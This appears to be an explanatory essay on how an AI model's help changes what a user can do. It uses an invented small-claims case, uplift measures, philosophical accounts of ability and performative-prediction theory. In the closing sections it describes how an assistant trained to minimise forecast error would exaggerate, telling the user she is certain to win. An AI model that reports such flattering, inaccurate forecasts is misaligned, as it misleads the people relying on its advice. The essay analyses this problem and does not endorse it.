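# Judging what a user can do when the AI's own help changes the answer

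## The question, and three meanings of what a user can do

People often ask an AI assistant whether they can pass an exam, repair a boiler, or argue a case in court. The answer depends partly on the person and partly on whether the assistant helps, what kind of help it gives, and whether the person will still have that help during the attempt. Past help matters too, since weeks of working with an AI can leave someone more or less able to manage without one.

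In this example, which is invented along with its numbers, Ana's former landlord has kept her deposit, and she asks an assistant whether she can bring a small-claims case herself. Her chance of success, meaning that she wins the case, is 30% if she prepares and argues it without AI, and 75% if she has the assistant's help from the first form to the hearing.

Now suppose Ana spends a month working on similar disputes with the assistant before filing, then goes to court alone. If the assistant did the work for her during that month, her chance of succeeding alone is 22%. If it gave her only hints and left the drafting to her, her chance is 55%. After a month without help or practice, it would have been 30%.

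| Before the attempt | During the attempt | Ana's chance | Kind of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | No AI | 30% | Unaided ability |
| No help | Assistant throughout | 75% | Assisted ability |
| A month of having the work done for her | No AI | 22% | Ability after help |
| A month of hints | No AI | 55% | Ability after help |

Unaided ability is how likely a person is to succeed without AI during the attempt. Assisted ability is how likely the same person is to succeed when using a stated AI in a stated way during the attempt. Ability after help is how likely the person is to succeed alone after a period of working with the AI. In this last case, Ana still has no AI in the courtroom, but working with it over the previous month has changed what she can do there.

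"Can I do this?" has several true answers, depending on the help Ana has now and the help she has had before. Today she probably can't do it alone, but she probably can with the assistant's help. After a month of hints, her chance of doing it alone is slightly better than even, while after a month of having everything done for her, it is lower than when she started. An assistant that tells her "yes, you can" is right if she has its help to the end, but wrong if her access runs out the night before the hearing.

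The case is invented, but situations like it are common. Stanford researchers found signs of AI-assisted writing in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians write the result of Ana's attempt as Y(h), where h is the assistant's help policy: what it gives (answers, hints, or nothing), when, and for how long. Y(h) is 1 if she wins and 0 if she loses. Ana has one of these potential outcomes for every policy the assistant might follow, and each percentage in the table is the chance that one of them equals 1. Only one can ever be observed. If Ana goes to court with the assistant and wins, nobody will find out what would have happened to her that day without it.

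Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), which builds on work by the statistician Donald Rubin, gives the standard statement of this difficulty. Holland defines the effect of a treatment on one person as the difference between their potential responses under the treatment and under some alternative, so an effect is always relative to that alternative. No one can observe both responses in the same person, so no one can observe the effect. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In one of Holland's examples, a fourth grader takes either a new year-long arithmetic programme or the standard one, and has a test score for only one of them at the end of the year.

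Holland compares the pupil with a light switch. With a switch, it seems easy to know both outcomes, because you can look while it is off, then turn it on and look again. This relies on two assumptions that people rarely notice. The first, temporal stability, is that the response does not depend on when the test happens. The second, causal transience, is that the earlier condition does not alter the later result.

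The assumption of causal transience fails for Ana. If she brings one claim with the assistant, lets it do her paperwork for a month, and then brings a similar claim alone, her chances are 75% the first time and 22% the second. The gap is 53 percentage points, but the assistant's help with the first claim raised her chances by only 45. The other 8 points are how far her chances of winning alone fell during the month in between. A month of hints would instead make the comparison understate the assistant's help. People learn and forget, so switching the help on and off in one person does not recover the missing outcome.

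The usual way around this is a randomized trial, which assigns many people to help or no help at random and estimates the average effect. Holland warns that when effects vary a lot from person to person, even a carefully estimated average may describe a given individual badly. That limits the trial's use here, because Ana asked about herself rather than the average plaintiff.

Another problem is that h treats "with the assistant" as one definite thing. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of how AI access changes human performance. The experts described models that change during a study, and AI tools so widespread that a condition without AI is hard to specify or enforce. If the company behind Ana's assistant updates the model halfway through her case, her 75% applies to a help policy that is no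 longer in use.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is how much access to an AI changes performance, relative to a stated comparison condition. For Ana, that condition is having no AI. Her uplift is 75% − 30% = 45 percentage points as a difference, or 75% ÷ 30% = 2.5 as a ratio, which means the assistant makes her two and a half times as likely to win. Both numbers would probably be smaller if the comparison were Ana with an older model.

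Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend the ratio for research on dangerous capabilities. They divide the performance of people with the AI by the performance of people without it, so 1.0 means no change and 5.0 means a fivefold increase. Because the ratio has no units, they consider it comparable across tasks with different measures, including subjective quality scores. That claim about comparability seems too strong. If raters score work from 1 to 7 and the AI moves the average from 2 to 4, the ratio is 2. If the same scale is relabeled 0 to 6, the averages become 1 and 3 and the ratio becomes 3, although the work is the same. Ratios need a measure with a true zero, such as the chance of success.

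Even for chances of success, the ratio doesn't show how likely success is. A rise from 2% to 5% is also an uplift of 2.5 times, but a person at 5% still fails nineteen times in twenty. The difference leaves out the starting point. A gain of 3 points is small for Ana, but it more than doubles the chance of success for someone who starts at 2%, and if the task is building a weapon, that relative increase may be the number to worry about. Reporting both underlying percentages is safest, because a reader can calculate the ratio and the difference from them.

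When the unaided chance is zero, the ratio goes to infinity because its denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues keep this result and treat it as a "novel-capability flag", meaning that the AI has let someone do something they previously could not, and that the case deserves the closest scrutiny. The flag is useful but coarse, since a move from 0% to 1% triggers it just as a move from 0% to 75% does. A study can also trigger it by chance. If each of twenty people working without AI has a 5% chance of success, there is about a 36% chance that all twenty fail, and the measured baseline will then be 0% instead of 5%.

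The word "uplift" implies a rise, but AI access can also leave performance unchanged or lower it. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral term "treatment effect". Paskov and colleagues call the phrase "human uplift study" a misnomer but keep it because it has become standard. In what follows, uplift can be negative.

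The same guidelines offer a template for stating a result in full, including the population and task, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the size of the change, the comparison and the period. Ana's version would say roughly that, for a first-time plaintiff with her claim, having this assistant from the first form to the hearing raises the chance of winning by 45 percentage points compared with having no AI. Saying only that "AI more than doubles your chances" leaves out most of those details.

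### The two ways help changes the answer

Help can change the result during the attempt, and it can also change the person beforehand. To separate these effects, we can split the help policy into a part before the attempt and a part during it, and write the result as Y(before, during). Ana's 45 points come from changing the second part while the first stays at "no help". The effect of a month's help comes from changing the first while the second stays at "no AI". Compared with a month without help, having the work done for her lowers Ana's result by 8 points (22% − 30%), and hints raise it by 25 (55% − 30%).

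In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) draws this distinction for tools that help people check whether claims are true, and proposes two measures. The Tool-Removal Cost compares people with and without the tool at one moment, after the same history of practice. The Epistemic Transfer Effect compares people who practised in different ways by testing them all later on new claims, without the tool. Trattner admits that the name of the first measure is slightly unfortunate. A large Tool-Removal Cost means that the tool is useful now, and does not show that anyone has lost a skill.

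In a hypothetical example from Trattner, whether practising with an AI taught people anything depends on the comparison. People who practised with the AI later score 70% without it, the same as people who practised the same task without AI, while people who did not practise score 60%. Having the tool at hand adds 20 points. Compared with ordinary practice, the AI practice left no extra skill, and the 20 points last only while the tool is available. Trattner calls this profile "verification on loan". The same people also gained 10 points compared with no practice, and they keep that gain without the tool. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone who reports that AI use "taught people nothing" has to say what else those people might have done with the time.

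The two effects also interact, which makes uplift a poor measure of whether the help did any good. Suppose Ana's chance with the assistant is 75% regardless of what happened in the month before. After a month of having the work done for her, her uplift from the assistant is 75% − 22% = 53 points, or a factor of 3.4. After a month of hints, it is 75% − 55% = 20 points, or a factor of about 1.4. A company that tracked only uplift would therefore rate the assistant much higher in the case where it left Ana less capable. Trattner notes that a bigger gap can come from a higher score with the tool, a lower score without it, or both, and recommends reporting the two scores alongside the gap.

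### Where the distinction matters

The clearest case is encouraging or discouraging someone. Suppose the assistant estimates from Ana's first messages that she would probably lose on her own, and advises her to drop the claim. The estimate is accurate, but the advice is bad if the assistant could have helped her throughout, because with that help she had a 75% chance of winning. The reverse mistake is to encourage her because of the 75% figure when the court does not allow phones at the hearing, so she could not use the assistant there.

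It also matters which part of the task the help covers. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of the rise in federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers, distinguishes access to drafting from effective access. Generative AI may help more people produce a complaint they can file without helping more of them get past a court's early review and obtain a meaningful result. A clean complaint that Ana wrote with the assistant is therefore weak evidence of how she will do before a judge. But the study also notes that some litigants value being heard in itself, so before the assistant can answer "can I do this?", it may first have to find out what the user hopes to get from the case.

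Teaching aims to improve what learners can do after help ends, and their performance during the help can be misleading. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky's older idea of the zone of proximal development describes a similar gap, between what a learner can do alone and with guidance. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) studied students learning to write proofs. Students with earlier access to AI earned higher homework scores while they had it, but there was no clear evidence that they did better on new proof problems by themselves. The study connects this with what education researchers call the assistance dilemma, in which help that improves performance now may not improve what students can do independently.

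The result can also be a loss, as with Ana's 22%. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in arithmetic and reading comprehension in which people who had an AI and then lost it did worse, and gave up more often, than people who had never had one.

Her 55% also has some support, though of a weaker kind. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, identifies the key distinction as whether AI use preserves or displaces the learner's own mental work, not reliance itself. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people solve a Connect Four or Othello puzzle with a chat assistant and then similar puzzles without it. Players who thought aloud to the assistant tended to play better afterwards (a correlation of 0.36), and those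 who asked outright for the solution tended to play worse (−0.22). The study didn't assign players to either habit, so the habits may not have caused the differences.

When a request is dangerous, a gain in the user's ability is the harm rather than the benefit, so the question is whether an answer would give someone an ability they lack. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that leading developers already phrase their commitments this way. OpenAI refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, and Anthropic refers to whether a model would "significantly help" someone deploy such weapons. Both phrases describe the difference between two potential outcomes, what someone could do with the model's help and what they could do without it. A test that stops once the model produces alarming text measures neither outcome, because it doesn't show whether the person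 could use the text or whether a web search would have served as well.

Earlier help also matters here, though it is easy to miss. If Ana's numbers applied to a harmful task, a user would start with a 30% chance of success, and a month of hints would raise it to 55% without further help. Helping with the final request would raise it to 75%. The assistant's uplift is therefore 20 points if measured at the final request, but 45 points if measured against a user who never had its help, and 25 of those points remain even if the assistant refuses the final request.

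## How philosophers treat ability that depends on help

Two people can disagree about whether Ana can win her case and both be right. Philosophers and linguists usually explain this by saying that "can" is incomplete on its own. To say that someone can do something means that their doing it is compatible with certain facts, and speakers rarely say which facts they have in mind.

### What "can" holds fixed

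The standard version of this idea comes from linguistics. Kratzer (1977), in *What 'Must' and 'Can' Must and Can Mean*, treats "can" as a relative word whose meaning is completed by a phrase like "in view of". It is therefore consistent to say that Ana can bring her own claim in view of the court's rules, but can't in view of her shifts at work.

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, set out a later form of the account before criticizing it. In this form, the context supplies a body of circumstances and a ranking. The circumstances leave open certain possible worlds (complete ways things could be), and the ranking picks out the best of them. "S can do A" is true if S does A in at least one of the best worlds. When the subject is ability, the ranking usually favors worlds in which the person's intrinsic features stay as they are.

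The best-known example comes from Lewis's *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976). An ape can't speak Finnish because the anatomy of its larynx and nervous system rules it out. Lewis can, in the sense that the same facts about him leave it open. But he never learned the language, so if the facts held fixed also include his lack of training, he can't speak Finnish either. Lewis advises choosing one set of facts and staying with it.

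On this account, adding facts can remove an ability but never create one. Suppose Ana's lease is in Finnish, which she doesn't read, and the assistant would translate it correctly if she asked. If we hold fixed only facts about Ana, she can find out what the lease says about deposits, because nothing about her body or education stops her from asking. To conclude that she can't, we have to add the fact that nobody helps her. Doing something "on your own" therefore takes more facts to specify than simply doing it, even though it sounds like the basic case.

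The account explains why the answers differ, but compatibility is a weak requirement. Mandelkern and colleagues imagine Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard, saying she can hit the bullseye on this throw. A bullseye is compatible with her physique and surroundings, so her claim is clearly true on this account, but it isn't clearly true. In *Ability and Possibility*, Schwarz (2020) traces many of the account's problems to the fact that even an accidental success counts as proof of ability. The same problem arises for Ana, because winning alone is compatible with the facts when her chance is 30%, but would be equally compatible at 1%.

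Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it. So if compatibility is only a matter of logic, Lewis can speak Finnish after all. A defender of the example can also hold fixed the laws of nature and the facts about how people learn languages. But this doesn't help with Susie's case, because her lucky throw would break no laws.

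People are more willing to say that someone was able to do something after that person has done it. Boylan (2019) observes in *Abilities and Success* that once a terrible darts player has hit the bullseye by a fluke, it is hard to deny that the player was able to hit it on that throw. By the same reasoning, if Ana wins once, she was able to win that day, but her win may be weak evidence that she can win her next case.

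### General and specific ability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses a trained tennis player to illustrate the difference between general and specific abilities. The player has the specific ability to serve when at the service line with a racquet and ball, but only the general ability when miles from a court with no racquet. The entry doesn't discuss helpers, and it isn't obvious where a helper fits in this distinction.

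An assistant within reach looks like part of the opportunity, as the racquet is, but unlike the racquet it supplies the skill that Ana lacks. With her phone in her hand, she seems to have the specific ability to find out what her lease says without the general ability to do so. This is awkward for the view that a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity, a view the encyclopedia describes as implicit in several recent theories.

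The encyclopedia also describes the opposite view, that having a general ability means having the specific ability across a range of circumstances. If the assistant is available in nearly all of those circumstances, Ana has the general ability too. Mandelkern and colleagues hold a similar view. When someone says that George can make great ratatouille, the relevant situations are normal ones in which he has the ingredients and tools, and nobody objects that he couldn't do it without a pan. Philosophers haven't settled whether an AI assistant is more like the pan or like a second cook. As assistants become ordinary equipment, "Ana can deal with a Finnish lease" could start to sound true even if Ana hasn't changed, which is a good reason to state the help explicitly.

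The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow and wide abilities comes closer to what is needed. Narrow abilities depend only on a person's internal constitution, so exact duplicates share them. Wide abilities also depend on the person's surroundings. The phone in Ana's pocket adds to her wide abilities, while a month of hints changes her narrow ones. Knowing what to ask and noticing when an answer doesn't fit her case is also partly her own skill, though it is of little use to her without someone or something to ask.

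### What would happen if she tried

Susie's bullseye wouldn't be up to her in the way that ability seems to require. The *conditional analysis*, which has roots in Hume, tries to capture this: S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried. It handles Susie better, since it is far from clear that she would hit the bullseye if she tried.

Whether Ana can find out what the Finnish lease says depends on what she would do if she tried. If she would ask the assistant, she would succeed, so she can. If she would struggle with a dictionary for an hour and give up, she can't, even though the assistant is on the same phone. This is right as a prediction of what will happen, but it is a strange answer to give Ana, because the natural reply is "of course you can, just ask".

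Critics of the analysis have found counterexamples in both directions. The philosopher Keith Lehrer describes someone who is offered a bowl of red candy but has a pathological aversion to it. He would succeed in taking a piece if he tried, but he can't bring himself to try, so the conditional is true even though he lacks the ability. A person too ashamed to ask for help could be in the same position. In the other direction, the golfer who misses an easy putt tried and failed, so the conditional is false, yet he seems to have had the ability. Defenders can reply that he kept the general ability and lacked only the specific one, but this doesn't answer the candy case. People can also do some things only when they aren't trying, such as breathing normally for the next five minutes.

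Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional and change what the person has to try. On their *act conditional analysis*, S can do A if and only if there is some practically available action B such that, if S tried to do B, S would do A. B can differ from A, so someone can breathe normally by getting on with some work. Ana can find out what her lease says by asking the assistant, even if she wouldn't have tried that first.

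Whether someone can do something depends partly on which actions count as "practically available" to them. Suppose Lizzie faces a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize, and gets a single press. She can press any button, including the winning one, but she doesn't know which it is, so it would be misleading to say that she can win the prize. Now suppose a plane is falling, and one button turns on the autopilot while the others ignite the fuel. A passenger who told the crew they could turn on the autopilot, without knowing which button to press, would be seriously at fault. Mandelkern and colleagues therefore suggest that an action normally counts as practically available only if the person could reasonably settle on it, which includes knowing that it would achieve the goal.

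On this view, "can" has a subjective reading, based on what the person knows, and an objective one, based on all the relevant facts. If Lizzie would win by pressing the seventh button but doesn't know that, a bystander who does know can truly say, in the objective sense, that she can win. Similarly, if Ana doesn't know that the assistant reads Finnish, she can find out what the lease says objectively but not subjectively. Once the assistant tells her "yes, paste it in here," she can do so in the subjective sense too. The answer helps make itself true, as some forecasts do.

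Whether someone can do something with help also depends on which verb describes it. With the translation in front of her, Ana has found out what her lease says, but she hasn't read Finnish. Mandelkern and colleagues leave open whether the meaning of "can" requires the connection between the person and the act to be more than accidental, and lean towards thinking that speakers only imply this. A later account by Lewis, published after his death, is stricter. It requires a basic action that would constitute the act, with no obstacle to doing that basic action. Asking for a translation may constitute getting the lease translated without constituting translating it. "Can I write a complaint?" and "Can I get a complaint written?" may therefore have different answers, and people often ask the first when they mean the second.

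One objection to the repair, raised in the encyclopedia, is that practical availability is itself a kind of ability, which the theory leaves unexplained. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that the new analysis doesn't escape the problem in Lehrer's case. Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, object that such theories take the ability to perform basic actions for granted, and doubt that any conditional approach will succeed. These objections matter little for someone like Ana, who can easily type a question, but they are central for the person too ashamed to ask, because we need to know whether asking is available to him before we can use the theory to judge what he can do.

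People say that the basketball player Stephen Curry can make a difficult shot even though he may well miss it more often than not. Mandelkern and colleagues, who describe an ability claim as a kind of hypothetical guarantee, explain this as a claim that he makes shots of that kind in a suitable proportion of normal cases. What proportion is suitable depends on how hard the shot is. The philosopher Romy Jaster builds proportions into the definition of ability, which requires success in enough of the relevant situations in which the person intends to act. Ana's 30% and 75% are proportions of this sort, but they don't include a threshold for saying that she can. How high her chance has to be before "you can" is good advice depends on what she would lose by trying.

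### Advice about what someone could do or would do

Winning in court takes many steps, and Ana may not complete them all. An adviser has to decide whether to assume that she will.

Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, discuss this question through Professor Procrastinate, a character from an earlier paper by the philosopher Holly Smith. Procrastinate is invited to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would never get round to writing it, even though nothing would prevent him, and that is the worst outcome. Declining is the second-best outcome, because someone else would then write a passable review.

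Possibilists hold that Procrastinate ought to accept, since accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Actualists hold that he ought to decline, since declining would actually turn out better. Both sides can agree that he is able to write the review, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), but they disagree about which sense of ability matters. He can write the review in the sense that he can accept and then sit down and write, but not in the sense that wanting today to write it later would be enough to get it written.

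Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, and their view has the peculiar result that Procrastinate ought to say no and also ought to say yes and then write, though he can't do both. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they reply that he can still do everything he ought. If he did say yes and write, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write after saying yes, so the reason for saying no would disappear. Which "ought" is relevant depends on which options are under discussion, and *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes them as saying that the choice of options "depends on exactly which question you want the answer to."

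Both positions have troubling implications. Possibilism can require an act that will predictably lead to disaster. Under actualism, people can escape duties by being unreliable, and in an extreme case a murderer ought to kill one person today because he would otherwise kill ten tomorrow.

Advice seems to favor the actualist. A friend who knows Procrastinate well should surely tell him to decline. Some possibilists agree, and conclude that the best advice can be false. The philosopher Fred Feldman compares it to directing a child who always does the opposite of what he hears. If lives depend on his turning right, you don't tell him to turn right. This reply is uncomfortable for an adviser who is supposed to be honest. A better possibilist reply is that some duties are conditional. The friend can say that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, but that if he isn't going to write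 it, he ought to decline. Likewise, an assistant can tell Ana that she has a good chance if she spends ten evenings preparing, and that she shouldn't pay the filing fee if she won't prepare. Timmerman defends a related hybrid view that is possibilist about what makes an act right and actualist about how to decide what to do.

### When the adviser might not follow through

Suppose the adviser is the one who may not follow through, rather than the person seeking advice, as in Procrastinate's case. Ana will put in the ten evenings, but to have a good chance she also needs the assistant's help next month, when she prepares for the hearing. She asks whether she should file. If the assistant reasons like Procrastinate's friend, it predicts that it won't help and advises her to drop the case.

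That prediction could be accurate and still be a bad basis for the advice. The friend can treat Procrastinate's laziness as given because the friend doesn't control it. The assistant does control its own help, so its position is more like Procrastinate's with the review. "I won't help you, so you can't do it" is an excuse, much like the ones that possibilists accuse actualists of allowing. Accuracy also can't settle which answer the assistant should give, since "no" followed by no help and "yes" followed by help could both turn out to be correct.

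In Lewis's time-travel story, Tim goes back to 1920 and lies in wait the following year to shoot his grandfather, who we know survived. Tim has a good rifle, plenty of practice and a clear line of fire, so in the ordinary sense he can do it, even though he won't. Lewis argues that fatalists take facts that are irrelevant to what a person can do, such as facts about the future, and disguise them as relevant ones. An assistant makes the same mistake if it treats its own future refusal as a limit on what it can do for Ana.

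But the assistant would be reckless to promise Ana every kind of help it could in principle give. Next month she may be talking to a different model, with other rules and no memory of this conversation. A middle position called securitism, which the encyclopedia associates with Douglas Portmore, handles this well. Roughly, it treats future conduct as given only where the agent has no control over it now. Procrastinate should therefore decline the review if no intention he could form today would get it written, but his habit of delay is no excuse if a firm intention today would be enough.

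On this view, the assistant should count the help it can secure now, such as writing out Ana's argument and the questions a judge is likely to ask. It should count next month's help only as far as there is reason to expect it. The assistant can encourage Ana to work during her ten evenings but can't make her, so it should go by what she is likely to do.

### Whether a tool can be part of the person

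All of this treats the assistant as something outside Ana. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that some tools are part of the user's mind. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, does the same after looking up the address in the notebook he always carries. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would count a process as part of someone's thinking when it happened in the head, we shouldn't exclude it merely because it happens elsewhere. On their view, Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it.

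Clark and Chalmers don't count every tool as part of the mind. Otto's notebook counts because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and automatically trusts what he finds there. He also accepted the information when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this is necessary. They allow that other people could sometimes play the same role, such as a waiter who remembers what a regular customer likes.

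The argument is about beliefs, but it extends naturally to abilities. If the notebook is part of Otto's memory, he can find the museum by himself. If a reliably available assistant is part of Ana in the same way, the 75% is her own ability, and taking away her phone is more like injuring her than removing a tool.

In the best-known reply, the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa call this kind of argument a "coupling-constitution fallacy". A process can depend closely on an object without the object being part of the process. On their view, Otto constantly uses his notebook, but it isn't part of his mind. Defenders answer that their case rests on the notebook doing the same job as memory, not just on how closely Otto is connected to it. Critics point out that human memory has features the notebook lacks, such as better recall for the first and last items in a list. The two sides disagree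 about how similar the notebook must be to memory to count as part of Otto's mind.

An AI assistant is a weaker candidate than Otto's notebook for being part of someone's mind. Ana's access can lapse, and the company can change the model overnight. Otto can also rely on his notebook without checking it because he wrote it. If Ana relied on the assistant that way, she would take on its mistakes, and if she checked its answers, she would no longer be trusting it automatically. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right and the assistant does qualify, a court that bans phones would still make her argue her case without it.

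## Forecasts and advice that change what they predict

An assistant can change the result of Ana's case just by telling her what her chances are. If she hears that she'll probably win, she may spend more evenings preparing, or file a claim she would otherwise have dropped. She may instead choose a harder task, such as suing for damages on top of the deposit, which lowers her chance of winning everything she asks for. If she hears that she'll probably lose, she may give up, or she may be alarmed enough to work harder.

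Let a be the chance of success that the assistant announces to Ana, and f(a) her actual chance once she has heard it. The announcement is accurate only if f(a) = a. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of f. To separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the help, suppose for now that the assistant gives the same help whatever it announces.

### Four ways a forecast can act on the result

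How many accurate announcements there are depends on how Ana reacts. The four rules below are invented.

| Case | Chance that results from announcing a | Accurate announcements |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.3 + 0.5a | 0.6 |
| Two | 0.2 if a is under 0.5, otherwise 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Three | 0.9 − 0.6a | 0.5625 |
| Four | 0.8 if a is under 0.5, otherwise 0.3 | None |

In case one, the more encouraging the forecast, the higher Ana's chance. Announcing 30% gives her a 45% chance, and announcing 90% gives her 75%. The only accurate announcement is 60%, the solution to a = 0.3 + 0.5a. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) calls this kind of rule "drift", because the forecast moves the true chance part of the way towards itself. In case one, the chance starts at 60% and moves halfway to the forecast.

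In case two, Ana prepares properly only if she hears that her chance is at least 50%. An assistant will therefore be right whether it tells her 20% or 80%.

Case three describes someone who gets careless when she is confident. Announcing a 90% chance leaves her with an actual chance of 36%. She is frightened if the announcement is 10%, and her actual chance is then 84%. The announcement that matches the resulting chance is 56.25%. An assistant that rounds to whole percentages would be slightly off, since announcing 56% produces 56.4%.

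In case four, if Ana hears a forecast under 50%, she goes to a legal clinic and gets enough help to win 80% of the time. If she hears 50% or more, she goes to court unprepared and wins 30% of the time. Any forecast under 50% is therefore too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high.

Institutions sometimes create reactions like case four on purpose. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counselors who offer extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a threshold. An assistant that helped only when it expected a user to fail would create the same kind of reaction, and there might then be no single accurate forecast it could give. It could instead give Ana two estimates, one for going to court alone and one for going with help.

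### Why the 1954 results need continuity

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people react to them and so prove them wrong. Two separate papers answered him in 1954, one by Herbert Simon on election polls and one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on market prices. As Palacio-Vera (2023) summarizes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, both papers showed that at least one correct public forecast exists if the outcome is a continuous function of the public forecast and both stay within bounds.

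Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but a single probability needs only a simple argument. The gap f(a) − a can't be negative when a is 0, because no chance is below 0, and it can't be positive when a is 1, because no chance is above 1. If f is continuous, the gap must therefore be zero for some a, and announcing that a is accurate. In case four, the gap jumps from about +0.3 just below 50% to −0.2 at 50%, so it skips zero.

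The result in case two also jumps, yet two announcements would be accurate. Continuity guarantees an accurate announcement but isn't necessary for one. If a higher forecast never lowers the result, an accurate announcement exists however many jumps there are. An accurate announcement can be impossible only where a tiny increase in the forecast makes the result fall sharply.

A critic might object that nobody's behavior flips at exactly 50%, so suppose instead that Ana's chance falls in a straight line from 80% to 30% as the announcement rises from 45% to 55%. An accurate announcement now exists, at about 50.8%, but it is hard to find. If the forecaster announces 50%, her chance becomes 55%, and if the forecaster announces 52%, it becomes 45%. As Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster has to know the whole reaction in advance, including how far people believe the forecast, and may never learn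 it.

Trial and error may not help either. In this smoothed version, if the assistant starts at 50% and keeps correcting itself to match the last result, it announces 55%, then alternates between 30% and 80% forever. The philosopher Roger Buck had taken the 1954 theorem to be about a series of failed forecasts that gradually catches up with people's reactions. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood it. Their theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but not that repeated correction will reach it.

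The guarantee is also weaker in more realistic economic models. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo proves that a forecaster who randomizes can match results on average whatever the shape of f. In case four, an assistant with many users could announce just under 50% to 40% of them and exactly 50% to the rest. The first group would win 80% of the time and the second 30%, so half of all users would win, as announced. But the assistant would have misled every user, by 30 points in the first group and 20 in the second, so this does little to help someone who asked about her own case.

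### Models that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) considers predictions that change the outcomes they predict, an effect that machine learning usually assumes away. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary training chooses a model's parameters, θ, to minimize the average loss on data from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on the model with those parameters. Changing θ then changes both the model's predictions and the data used to test them. The goal is to minimize the *performative risk*, the model's average loss on data from D(θ).

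A model can then be good in two senses. A *stable* model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. An *optimal* model has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data it produces. When the prediction is a single announced probability and the loss is squared error, the stable announcements are exactly the accurate ones, but the optimal announcement may be inaccurate.

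In case one, the forecast with the lowest error is not the accurate one. Announcing 60% is stable and accurate, and its average squared error is 0.24. Announcing 100% lowers that error to 0.20, the lowest possible, even though Ana's real chance is then 80%. The exaggeration adds 0.04 to the error, but raising her chance to 80% makes the result more predictable, which subtracts 0.08. An assistant trained only to minimize this error would therefore tell Ana that she was certain to win.

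Perdomo and colleagues also study repeated retraining, where a developer keeps retraining a model on the data that result from using its previous version. They prove that this converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For squared error on a single announced probability, γ and β are equal, so the slope of f must be between −1 and 1.

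Cases one and three meet the condition. Starting from 30%, case one moves to 45%, 52.5% and 56.25%, halving its distance from 60% each time. Case three overshoots 56.25% at each step, moving from 30% to 72%, 46.8% and 61.9%, but gets closer to it each time. Case four alternates between 30% and 80% forever, like an example in the paper where the model alternates between 0 and 1.

Case two doesn't meet the condition, but retraining still settles, at 20% if it began below 50% and at 80% if it began above. A group of users who received low forecasts at first would keep receiving them, and their results would keep confirming the forecasts. Stability alone doesn't protect underrepresented groups, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a version of retraining that aims for both stability and this protection.

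### Scoring an adviser for accuracy

An adviser with one client can't retrain on her results, but someone can still reward it for accuracy. The usual tool is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting what it believes. This works as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasts that do affect the outcome.

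They show that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one accurate forecast in which a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty. The mistake is small in case three, where announcing 54.5% scores best under squared error but leads to a 57.3% chance. In case one, the mistake is 20 points.

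For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can design scoring rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as they like, if there is a known limit on how sharply outcomes respond to the forecast. But under these rules, a human expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can achieve arbitrary accuracy in this way.

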